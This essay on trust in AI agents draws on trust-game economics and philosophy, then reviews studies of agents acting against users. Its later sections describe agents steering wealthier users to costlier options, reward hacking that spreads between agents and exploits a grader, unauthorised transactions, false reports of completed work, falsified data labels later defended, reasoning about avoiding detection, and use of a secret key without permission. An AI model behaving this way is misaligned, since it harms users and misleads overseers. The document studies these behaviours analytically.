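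The trust game, also known as the investment game, measures what people do when nothing stops them from exploiting someone. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced it in 1995, and EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* describes it. Two strangers each start with $10. The first can send any part of it to the second, and the experimenters triple that amount. The second then decides how much to return. The players never learn each other's identity and play only once, so reputation, contracts and punishment don't affect their choices. If both cared only about money, the second would return nothing, and the first, expecting this, would send nothing.

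Thirty of the 32 first players sent money, and the average amount was $5.16. Among the 28 second players whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent. On average, the first players lost 50 cents. Berg and colleagues repeated the game with new players who had seen a summary of these results. The new first players sent slightly more ($5.36) and gained $1.10 on average. Six of 24 second players returned $1 or nothing.

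| Second players whose partner sent more than $1 | No information about earlier games | Shown the earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Returned $0 or $1 | 12 of 28 (43%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Returned more than the partner sent | 12 of 28 (43%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| First players' average gain or loss | −$0.50 | +$1.10 |

In these experiments, many people honoured a trust that they could have exploited without penalty, but a large minority did not. The willingness to send money seems robust. Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing (2000) prompted players to think strategically and changed how they presented the game, and to their surprise none of this reduced the amounts sent. But Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, quote a survey of such experiments that puts the return to trust at around zero.

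The trust game measures how people treat someone who is exposed to them, but it is an imperfect model of opportunism because second players who keep the money have hidden nothing and broken no promise. It also pairs people with people, and some evidence suggests that this matters. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 versions of the game with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount sent depended on whether the other player was real or simulated. Researchers have to measure separately how often an AI system or its provider exploits people.

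### Whether expecting opportunism produces it

McKnight and Chervany describe a spiral in which closely controlled subordinates withhold information. The management scholars Sumantra Ghoshal and Peter Moran raised a more troubling objection in 1996. As Klein Woolthuis and colleagues summarise it, formal control signals distrust, and this distrust provokes opportunism, which then requires more control.

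*Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations* discusses research showing that punishing people for not cooperating can undermine their trust in each other. PsyPost's *Strong external governance makes top managers more prone to cheat* describes a study of large American companies from 1999 to 2012. When the share held by long-term investors who watch management closely rose from 4.5 to 11.2 percent, the likelihood of financial fraud rose by 36 percent. This is only a correlation, and closely watched companies may just get caught more often.

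Felin and Foss (2008), in *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics*, doubt that a false theory of human behaviour can become true for long because people believe it. They point out that economists have assumed for decades that people are perfectly informed and rational, and people have not become so. Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2009), in *How and Why Theories Matter*, responded that theories can become self-fulfilling under certain conditions, including that people know the theory and can make choices. Staff at an AI provider could meet those conditions, but it is less clear that an AI booking agent would behave worse because its user suspects it.

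Williamson made his best reply to Ghoshal and Moran well before they wrote. Hodgson quotes a 1979 passage in which Williamson says it is enough that less opportunistic people are "difficult to ascertain ex ante" (in advance) and that most of them would act opportunistically for a large enough gain. In 1993 he added that safeguards protect a well-behaved majority from a determined minority. For example, a bank can check every borrower's income without believing that most borrowers lie.

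This reply justifies some safeguards, but it doesn't show that heavy ones are harmless. If Ghoshal and Moran are right about a particular kind of supervision, it might add to the minority of opportunists it was meant to catch. AI also somewhat changes how hard it is to identify opportunists. Many travellers may use the same model, so what one learns about it can help the others, which is less true of a human travel agent. But that knowledge may go out of date whenever the provider replaces the model.

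### Coleman's condition and what a safeguard can change

If exploitation is possible but not certain, trusting is a gamble, and Coleman treats it as one. He writes p for the probability that the trustee is trustworthy, G for what the truster gains if so, and L for what they lose if not. Someone with no particular taste or distaste for risk should trust when p/(1 − p) is greater than L/G. Rearranged, trusting pays when

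pG > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L/(G + L).

Suppose the agent would save the traveller time and money worth $40, and a bad outcome would cost them $360. The probability of a good outcome, p, must then exceed 360/400, or 0.90, for the traveller to gain on average. Over ten trips, nine good ones would gain $360 and one bad one would lose it all. Using an agent that succeeded 88 percent of the time would cost the traveller $8 a trip on average, even though that rate might sound reliable.

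The p in this calculation covers every reason for a bad outcome, including honest mistakes. Opportunism makes p harder to estimate, because an opportunist's behaviour depends on what there is to gain. If most people would act dishonestly for a large enough gain, a hundred honest hotel bookings are weak evidence of how a trustee will behave with access to someone's savings.

Setting aside G, a safeguard can work by changing p, L, or what the truster knows about p. The table shows two of these.

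| | p | L | p needed | Average result per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.88 | $360 | 0.90 | −$8 |
| More reliable trustee | 0.95 | $360 | 0.90 | +$20 |
| Refund that caps the loss | 0.88 | $60 | 0.60 | +$28 |

Better knowledge can help even if the trustee doesn't change. Suppose half the agents on the market deliver 98 percent of the time and half only 80 percent. A traveller who cannot tell them apart faces an average p of 0.89 and should refuse them all, but would gain $32 a trip if able to identify the better ones. Coleman notes that p is often the least well known of the three quantities, which is why merchant bankers work so hard to gather information. Players in repeated trust games seem to learn mostly from their partners' conduct. *Trust learning in the repeated Trust Game*, which combined 68 studies, found that how often a partner reciprocated influenced this learning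 far more than anything else. An opportunist could exploit that by behaving well until the stakes are high.

Third parties can also help, and Coleman distinguishes two kinds. Advisers improve the truster's knowledge of p by sharing their judgement of the trustee, and they risk only their reputation. Guarantors reduce L by bearing the loss themselves. Hambros was a guarantor when it had the Amsterdam bank pay the shipyard, because it would have owed the money even if the shipowner had defaulted.

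These changes have different effects on trust as McKnight and Chervany define it. Learning that an agent is reliable gives the traveller a reason to depend on it without control. A refund leaves the traveller with less to lose, so they need less trust to depend on the agent. The effect of raising p depends on how it is raised. If the provider fixes a fault in the agent, the agent becomes more trustworthy, but if the agent behaves well only to avoid a penalty, a traveller who counts on the penalty is relying on control.

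Williamson would not call any of this "trust", since he considers calculated trust "a contradiction in terms". He prefers to speak of credible commitments, such as a binding guarantee, which lower the risk of a deal and so allow a better price. His view seems too strict for McKnight and Chervany's definition, which does not limit how people become willing to depend. A traveller who calculates that p is above 0.90 and hands over the card still trusts the agent if they feel reasonably secure and are not counting on any control.

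## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

Many philosophers hold that people can trust only someone who could care about them or owe them something. On this view, the traveller who hands over the card relies on the AI booking agent, much as people rely on an alarm clock, but does not trust it, however secure the traveller feels. The traveller can trust only the people who build or run the agent.

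### The objection from betrayal

The philosopher Annette Baier wrote in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that the great moral philosophers had left barely a sketch of a moral theory of trust. Most later work starts from her distinction between trust and reliance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Baier thought that trust can end in betrayal, while mere reliance can end only in disappointment. The owner of an alarm clock that fails to ring is disappointed but not betrayed. For Baier, a truster counts on the other person's goodwill, not on their habits, fears or self-interest. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997), she recalls that she first described trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". She adds that a truster need not have chosen this vulnerability or thought about betrayal.

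The encyclopedia gives the example of a sexist employer who treats women well only because he fears legal sanctions. If the women who work for him know this, they can rely on him, but he cannot betray them. Baier objects to his motive. McKnight and Chervany would also say that the women do not trust him, but their reason would be that the women depend on the law, which is a form of control.

Defining trust as reliance on goodwill fits some cases poorly. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim, and a patient may trust a surgeon's professionalism without expecting any warmth. Some philosophers therefore replace goodwill with obligation. Philip Nickel, for instance, holds that in trusting someone, we ascribe an obligation to them. A patient who trusts a doctor to read a scan carefully predicts that she will, but also thinks she ought to and may blame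 her if she doesn't.

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that AI systems cannot be trusted. They have no goodwill because they have no motivation, and they cannot bear obligations because it makes no sense to blame them. If a system misses a disease and the patient dies, people will hold the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible. Hatherley compares trusting an AI system to trusting the sun to rise, which he thinks nobody does in any familiar sense, however confident they are that it will rise. He also worries that if AI systems outperform doctors, doctors may have to defer to them, and patients will then depend on something that cannot return their trust. He concedes that little would change if AI remained a tool like the stethoscope, because patients would still trust the doctor's judgement.

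*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) also concludes that AI can be relied on but not trusted. On Ryan's account, a truster has confidence in the trustee, believes it competent, is vulnerable to it, could be betrayed by it, and expects it to act from goodwill or commitment. Ryan grants that AI can meet the first three conditions. Some theories of trust require only these, but he thinks those theories describe reliance. He discusses a story by the philosopher Herman Tavani, in which a self-driving car's robot chauffeur refuses to run a red light although the passenger's wife urgently needs to get to a hospital. Tavani felt let down by the robot but thought it unfair to accuse it of betrayal, since its programming left it no choice.

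In 2020, Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and regarded anything more general as speculative. Agents that book trips, write code and answer email are no longer narrow in this sense. But a wider range of skills does not give a system goodwill or make it answerable for what it does.

### Trust without goodwill

Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group, called the group's own idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the reasoning behind this charge:

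1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motivations or goodwill, or adheres to moral obligations.
2. AI systems have none of these.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

The conclusion does not make AI untrustworthy. It makes the question meaningless, like asking what colour a number is.

Zanotti and colleagues accept the second premise for current systems and reject the first. They argue that the word "trust" is useful because it covers things that reliability leaves out. An algorithm that detects skin cancer might do very well in tests and still work badly on dark skin, because the training images included too little of it, and nobody may be able to explain its diagnoses. They therefore propose a separate notion of trust for AI, which shares a core with trust between people. In both cases the truster is vulnerable, and the trustee must be reliable, but reliability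 is not enough. A person on a rickety ladder also gets some assurance from the moral obligations of the colleague holding it. With AI, fairness, transparency and human oversight replace those obligations.

A critic could accept all these requirements and call the result fair and reliable AI rather than trustworthy AI. The appeal to oversight is also hard to reconcile with McKnight and Chervany's definition of trust, because a patient who feels safe only when a human oversees the AI is relying on control.

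In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) base trust on a contract instead of goodwill. They define trusting an AI system as accepting vulnerability to it and believing that it will uphold some contract, which they argue anyone discussing such trust should state explicitly. They imagine two systems that each answer a yes-or-no question correctly half the time. One guesses at random, and the other has a bias that an explanation reveals. The biased system might, for example, be right about 90 percent of salaried loan applicants and 10 percent of self-employed ones. With equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is still 50 percent, but a loan officer can sensibly trust it under a contract that covers only salaried applicants.

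This fits the idea that trust is specific to a situation, and it does not require the trustee to have a mind. A traveller could trust the agent to stay within a budget and leave work email alone, without having any view about its motives. The weakness is that such limits, like all contracts in Williamson's view, cannot cover everything. An agent could respect the budget and still pick the worst hotel that fits it. Between people, goodwill is supposed to fill such gaps.

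Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that objects can betray people, which the objection assumes they cannot. He describes a form of trust in which a person relies on something and puts its reliability out of mind. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests every step, while on a pavement the same person thinks about other things. After a driver hit his car head-on, Nguyen still relied on other drivers and his opinion of their goodwill did not change, but he could no longer stop worrying about them. He thinks he had lost his trust in them.

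Nguyen attributes the feeling of betrayal to integration. People feel betrayed by a failing memory, although it has no obligation to them, because they had treated it as part of themselves. A collapsing bookshelf is annoying, but faulty steering feels worse because the driver uses the car almost as a limb. Nguyen does not claim that a rope deserves moral criticism. He thinks there are at least two forms of trust, and that the traditional theories describe one of them.

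Of these replies, Nguyen's comes closest to willingness to depend without control, because a person who has stopped questioning something has usually stopped supervising it too. But a traveller who recalculates the odds before every trip, finds them good and hands over the card without supervision is willing to depend while still questioning. Nguyen also points out a danger of unquestioning trust. The makers of a search engine can change how it works without its users noticing, and so change how those users direct their attention. The provider of a booking agent can do the same.

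### Which parts of the definition need a mind

McKnight and Chervany wrote about trust between people, but their five elements describe the truster and the circumstances. Three of them (possible harm, dependence and a specific situation) can all be present when the trustee is a machine. The other two, felt security and a lack of reliance on control, are attitudes of the truster. The trustee need not know that anyone is depending on it. Biccheri, Borgo and Ferrario note in *On the Relation of Instrumental Dependence* that Castelfranchi and Falcone use the term "weak delegation" for cases where the trustee does not know, which can involve artefacts as well as people.

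Beliefs about an AI system support a person's willingness to depend on it, and some of those beliefs can be true only if the system has a mind. A system can be competent and predictable without a mind, but it needs one to be benevolent or honest in the ordinary senses of those words. Some forms of control also require a mind, since a threat works only on something that cares about the outcome.

| | Can a person be willing to depend on it? | Could it have goodwill? | Could it owe anyone anything? | Does its conduct when watched predict its conduct when unwatched? |
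|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Guide dog | Yes | Probably | No | Mostly |
| Chess program | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AI agent that adapts to being watched | Yes | No, on Hatherley's and Ryan's view | No, on the same view | No |

Drivers cross a bridge willingly, and engineers can estimate how likely it is to hold. Biccheri and colleagues explain that engineers often express reliability as the probability that a system will run for a given time without failing. An inspector's presence does not make the bridge stronger, so a load test is good evidence of whether it will hold on an ordinary day.

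Ryan groups dogs with lifts and computers, as things that can disappoint but not betray. His example is a pet that tears up a couch, but a guide dog is harder to place. It seems attached to its handler, and trainers teach it to disobey a command that would lead the handler into traffic. It may well have something like goodwill, but hardly anyone thinks it has obligations. A guide dog might pass Baier's test and fail Nickel's, so the two versions of the objection exclude different things.

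A chess program has no goodwill or obligations, but it behaves as though it wanted to win. Describing it that way predicts its moves well. Biccheri and colleagues mention that some philosophers justify talk of trustworthy artefacts on similar grounds. A player who uses the program to prepare for a match can leave it running overnight without worrying that it will analyse less carefully. Pursuing a goal therefore does not by itself make a system risky to leave alone.

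Suppose instead that the agent adapts to being watched, and serves the traveller well on 99 percent of trips when every payment waits for approval but on only 70 percent when none does. As before, a good trip is worth $40 and a bad one costs $360, so the agent must succeed more than 90 percent of the time to be worth using. After many supervised trips, the traveller expects to gain about $36 a trip (0.99 × 40 − 0.01 × 360) and drops the approval step. The traveller then loses an average of $80 a trip (0.70 × 40 − 0.30 × 360). More supervised trips would only make the traveller more confident in the mistaken $36 estimate.

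The traveller was willing to depend on this agent, so the definition counts the attitude as trust, even if it was badly founded. The loss is the same whether or not the agent has a mind. Biccheri and colleagues point out that probabilistic methods suit random failures but not deliberate attacks, and a system that responds to observation resembles an attacker in this respect, even if it does nothing deliberately.

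### Opportunism without intentions

Williamson's opportunism involves guile, and guile normally implies an intention to mislead. If AI systems have no intentions, the word seems to fit only the companies that provide them. But it also has a useful functional sense that does not depend on intentions. A system is opportunistic in this sense if its conduct meets two conditions:

- it advances some result at the truster's expense, such as the system's score in training or the provider's revenue;
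- it succeeds because the truster cannot see or correct it, and would stop paying off if they could.

Some orchids meet both conditions. Their flowers resemble female bees and attract males, which pollinate them but get no nectar. The resemblance has spread because it fools the males, without any intent on the orchid's part. Training can select for behaviour in a similar way, which supports Kuipers's argument that a system that maximises a badly chosen measure will exploit cooperative partners.

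The functional sense still separates opportunism from honest mistakes. An agent that misreads 5/6 and books the wrong date harms the traveller, but the mistake serves no goal. The direction of the errors can help tell the two apart. If an agent chose the wrong hotel 40 times at random, one might expect about half of those hotels to be cheaper than the right one. If 38 are more expensive and pay the provider a commission, the errors are probably not random. Behaving better when watched is weaker evidence of opportunism on its own, because an approval step may just give the agent another chance to catch its errors.

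The argument that dependence invites exploitation still applies to a system that is opportunistic only in the functional sense, which implies no blame. The argument requires that the system's objective diverge from the truster's, whether or not the system knows or cares. The sensible response is different, however. A dishonest employee may react to a warning or to shame, but such a system needs retraining, and its provider may need a different incentive.

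### Who answers for a failure

Ryan fears that talk of trustworthy AI will help companies escape blame. He discusses Andreas Matthias's argument that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan answers that companies already have a duty to ensure their products do no harm, and that making a product more autonomous does not remove that duty. He thinks it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car's software made the decision. In his view, eBay users rely on the site's algorithms but trust the company. Hatherley likewise observes that trusting an AI system places a responsibility on "seemingly anyone but the AI system".

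Jacovi and colleagues also use the word "trust", but without shifting responsibility away from developers. They speak of contracts partly because a contract implies an obligation on the developer. A traveller can consistently be willing to depend on an AI agent while holding only its provider answerable. Responsibility shifts away from the developer or provider if people treat the system as the party that made the promise. Whether the word "trust" encourages them to do so is an empirical question.

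### The case for healthy distrust

The philosophers' objection mostly doesn't apply to distrust, because people can have good reasons to be wary of a system that has no motives. Peters and Visser recommend some healthy distrust as a way to notice a system's errors. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, extend the idea to systems that make no errors. They imagine a health insurer that uses AI to estimate people's risk of illness and then raises their premiums. Even if independent agencies had certified that the system met every requirement, a customer could reasonably distrust it because the insurer earns more if the scores are too high, or because nobody can see how the system calculates them. The distrust concerns how the insurer uses the system, so improving the software alone would not resolve it.

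Paaßen and colleagues hold that a person can both trust and distrust the same system. The traveller might trust the agent to find flights but distrust its ranking of hotels that pay a commission. They cite psychological research in which distrustful people did better than trusting ones in unusual situations, where routine strategies fail. But distrust also leads people to reject true information.

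Distrust also needs a basis. A doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis is trusting her own experience with the disease, and a computer scientist might doubt it after spotting a flaw in the image. Many people consult an AI system because they lack such knowledge. No one can question everything at once, which is why Nguyen thinks people need unquestioning trust. The traveller has to choose what to question, and has more reason to question the hotels that pay commission than the departure times.

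One objection to distrust is that it delays useful technology. Paaßen and colleagues think the delay is worthwhile for many current uses, given past cases of discrimination, surveillance and data theft. Their argument is stronger for the insurer's scores than for a tool that people choose and can stop using. Refusing to use an accurate diagnostic system can also lead to deaths.

The insurer's customer also differs from the traveller in not having chosen to depend on the system. Paaßen and colleagues borrow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk, which comes from one's own decision, and danger, which comes from outside. The insurer takes a risk by using the system, and the customer faces a danger. Someone who never decided to depend on a system has not shown the willingness that McKnight and Chervany call trust, and asking such a person to trust it makes little sense. Distrust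 may not protect them either. Workplace rules may require an employee to follow a system's output, and a welfare applicant may have no other way to apply. For such cases Paaßen and colleagues look to institutions and regulators, because the individual can be right to distrust the system and still have to use it.

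## Behaviour of AI systems that works against their users

How much distrust a booking agent deserves depends on what AI systems do with the information and freedom people give them. An agent that fails its user may have made an error, and errors have no consistent direction. It may instead have a trained tendency, which is a consistent bias produced by training, whether or not anyone intended it. The most worrying cause is strategy, where the system chooses an action because it will mislead someone or escape notice. Strategy is closest to Williamson's guile, but a trained tendency can still be opportunistic in the functional sense if it serves some result at the user's expense and works because the user cannot see it.

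### Dearer flights for wealthier users

The traveller gave the agent access to an inbox so that it could deal with hotels and airlines, but the same inbox may contain a tax return. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use such information when they recommend things to buy. They built three catalogues of 200 items each: flights from Denver to Chicago ($91 to $883), health insurance plans in one part of Colorado ($85 to $1,350 a month), and doctoral programmes in computer science. In about 325,000 trials, thirteen models searched these catalogues on behalf of synthetic users and recommended five items each time.

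The 32 synthetic users were all called Alex and covered every combination of five traits with two levels each: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The 16 wealthy users and the 16 poorer ones therefore had the same mix of other traits. All of them made the same requests, asking for a flight, the cheapest flight, the most comfortable flight or a flight under $200, with similar versions for the other purchases. Prices never changed, so an agent could treat users differently only by picking different items for them. Priyanshu and colleagues compared the average price of the items an agent recommended to wealthy users with the average for poorer users.

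Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users, although nobody had told them to consider wealth. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the strongest effect overall, with gaps of $198 on flights and $284 a month on insurance. GPT-5.5's gaps were $92 and $122, respectively. Two of the smallest models showed hardly any gap on flights, Qwen3.5-2B because it looked up the user's finances in only 30 percent of trials, and GPT-5-nano because it looked them up but made little use of them.

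Priyanshu and colleagues also compared these recommendations with ones that agents made without any personal information. On average, the recommended flights were $85 more expensive for wealthy users and $51 cheaper for poorer users. Insurance was $172 more expensive for wealthy users and $14 cheaper for poorer users, though the $14 difference may be due to chance.

Priyanshu and colleagues call the pattern "adversarial delegation" because the private information that makes a personal agent useful also lets it act against its user. Shops have long used such data to charge people different prices. Here the shop's prices stay the same, and the buyer's own agent steers the buyer. They use the term without assuming that an agent has intentions.

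### Asking for the cheapest option and hiding information

A request for the cheapest flight leaves an agent very little room for judgement, unlike a request for "a flight". Yet when asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed flights that averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poorer ones, a gap of $208. The gap should have been zero, because the agent could have listed the same five cheapest flights for everyone. GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 had much smaller gaps, of $21 and $20, so most of Opus 4.8's overall gap seems to have come from requests that did not ask for a low price. When agents offered wealthy users a more expensive itinerary, they rarely mentioned that a cheaper one existed or that the user's apparent wealth had influenced the choice.

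Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that agents interpret "cheapest" relative to what the user can comfortably afford. A price limit is harder to reinterpret, and setting one brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A traveller who cares about cost would probably do better to set a limit than to ask for something cheap.

Another possible remedy is to hide information from the agent. The table gives the flight gap for five of the models, averaged over all four kinds of request. In the first three columns the agent could look up the user's profile, and in the last two it had only emails.

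| Model | Full profile | Finances hidden | Employment hidden | Whole inbox | Two emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $4 | $224 | $59 | $248 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $17 | $197 | $91 | $175 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | −$11 | $117 | $23 | $68 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | −$1 | $123 | $41 | $149 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | −$2 | $25 | $5 | $13 |

Hiding the user's finances almost closed the gap, while hiding employment tended to widen it. GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 a month when the user's job was hidden. Priyanshu and colleagues think that, without employment details, the agents gave more weight to the financial details they still had.

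However, hiding finances was bound to work in this experiment. The synthetic users covered every combination of traits, so half of the wealthy ones were hourly or entry-level workers and half lived in low-income neighbourhoods. An agent that could not see a user's finances therefore had nothing to infer them from. Among real people, wealth, job and address tend to be correlated, so hiding one field would probably achieve less. Priyanshu and colleagues warn that agents can reconstruct wealth from such traits, which is plausible, but their results with hidden profile fields do not demonstrate it.

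Their results with emails are better evidence that hiding a profile is not enough. Each inbox held ten messages, two for each trait, with identical subject lines for both groups. An email headed "Your Annual Tax Filing" contained capital gains of $847,000 for a wealthy user and wages of $31,400 for a poorer one. Agents that saw only the subject lines showed no significant gap. When agents saw the whole inbox, the flight gap was on average a third as large as when they saw the full profile. Letting an agent open only two emails often widened the gap, because the agent chose which two. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails first in 97 percent of these trials.

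### Whether the steering harms anyone

Priyanshu and colleagues stress that a price gap alone does not show harm, because they measured what agents recommended, not whether it suited the user. A wealthy user might be glad of a business-class seat, and a poorer user may well want an agent that goes straight to the cheap flights. The more expensive insurance plans tended to offer more comprehensive cover and a lower deductible, which is the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts paying. On this reading, the steering is welcome personalisation, like that of a good human travel agent who knows the client.

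The comparison with a human travel agent is weaker than it looks, because an agent who books business class for a regular client usually knows that the client likes it, whereas a tax return shows only that a person could pay. Also, after a plain request with no price preference, recommendations to wealthy users rose by about 36 percentile points in the price ranking, while those to poorer users barely moved. Tailoring to each group's tastes might have shifted recommendations for both.

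Personalisation is hardest to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest option. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave poorer users much cheaper flights in response to the same request, so the difference came from the user's profile and not from a reading of "cheapest" that rules out, say, two stops and a dawn departure. Priyanshu and colleagues regard this as a clear case of an agent replacing the user's goal with another.

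The steering looks like a trained tendency, and nothing in the results suggests that it was strategic. Random errors would not so consistently favour more expensive options for wealthy users. Models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families, which different companies trained, also steered individual users in similar ways (correlations of 0.74 to 0.95).

The steering is less clearly opportunism, even in the functional sense, because nobody in the experiment earned anything from a more expensive ticket. It would be opportunism if training had rewarded such recommendations, perhaps because people rate them as attentive, but Priyanshu and colleagues did not examine how the models were trained. A provider that took a commission could profit from this tendency without having asked for it.

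### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also misuse their freedom of action. One example is reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Coding tasks are convenient for studying such misuse because researchers can inspect every line an agent writes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

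Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code was certain to fail. The instructions prohibited bypassing the tests or tailoring code to them, and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. Agents that cheated wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected, so anyone who relied on the passing result would have faulty code that appeared to work.

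In most of the experiments, agents could also open a record of what their teammates had submitted, usually labelled as accepted or rejected. The rates below come from several experiments.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
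| Network of 256 agents, no neighbour cheating | 2% |
| Network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour cheating | 44% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected. In the networks, Vaid planted one cheater among 256 agents and let each agent see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated grew from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds.

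Some agents also cheated without any example to copy. In teams whose record was still empty, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling teams that their code would count as accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given that sentence, while team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 without it.

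Evidence is mixed on whether the habit of cheating lasts. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70 percent of those that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

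Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially early on. With one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record labelled a cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat the label as permission, which fits the finding that they copied an identical cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted. Agents that have run out of honest methods may also take a working one from the record, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats too. Error is a poor explanation for either pattern, because these agents broke an explicit rule by writing code aimed at the faulty test. Strategy does not fit very well either, since a calculating agent would have little reason to copy a cheat that a reviewer had just rejected. The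 results look more like a trained tendency to pass tests, which cues from the group can strengthen or weaken. The behaviour also fits the functional definition of opportunism, because the agent passes only as long as the automatic check cannot detect a cheat.

Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up.

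Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is unclear how often one would arise naturally. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's account of a case where one did. A hundred agents were working together on 71 open problems in mathematics and had correctly solved 37 of them within an hour. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader, and over the next 27 minutes the group used it to get credit for the other 34. According to Google DeepMind, some agents were reluctant at first but gave in under competitive pressure.

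The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that picked up bad behaviour through a shared message board. The agents would probably not have found the board unless they had already been looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have influenced agents that were unusually open to them. Incidents like this therefore do not show how contagious cheating is. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem by controlling what each agent sees.

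### What developers find in their own models

AI developers publish some of their own capability and safety test results for new models in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions confusing, but every task had a safe solution. On the relevant tasks, Sol carried out unauthorised transactions 38.0 percent of the time and Astra 6.8 percent. When OpenAI added instructions about when to ask the user for approval, as it does by default for customers, the rates fell to 7.4 percent for Sol and 4.3 percent for Astra.

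The test does not show whether these transactions were errors or came from a tendency to finish the job no matter what, though a traveller would have lost the money in either case. Sol's large improvement suggests that it often bought things because it had no clear guidance on when to ask.

False reports about completed work are harder to explain as misunderstandings. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they might provoke dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol left out that fact ten times as often as Astra. Neither result proves that Sol misreported strategically, since training could have rewarded confident reports. But a user who cannot inspect the work must rely almost entirely on the report.

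Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found behaviour that seemed more strategic. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol in 36 of 100. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction, which an honest mistake would not explain. Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do.

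Anthropic describes a milder pattern in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. Its monitoring found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions it covered. The model took these actions to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own, and Anthropic found no strategic deception over long tasks. However, Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed system prompt instructions to assert something it knew to be false. The company that deploys a model usually writes the system prompt, so the model could mislead a user by following the company's instructions.

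There is also some direct evidence that training produces these tendencies. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that cheating on tasks increased more than any other kind of misbehaviour during post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic traced at least some of the effects to particular training data. The summary also mentions one possible case of strategic behaviour, in which the model's reasoning explicitly referred to avoiding detection. In a later statement about cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

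### From test results to ordinary use

Most of these rates are poor guides to what a typical user will experience. OpenAI designed many of its tests to provoke failures and warns that the rates will not match those in ordinary use. The test closest to ordinary use replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, with another AI system simulating the tools' responses. An automated monitor looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 of Astra's responses (0.063 percent) and 73 of Sol's (0.135 percent). In one flagged case, a user had asked why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra used a service's secret key to read Slack messages without asking first.

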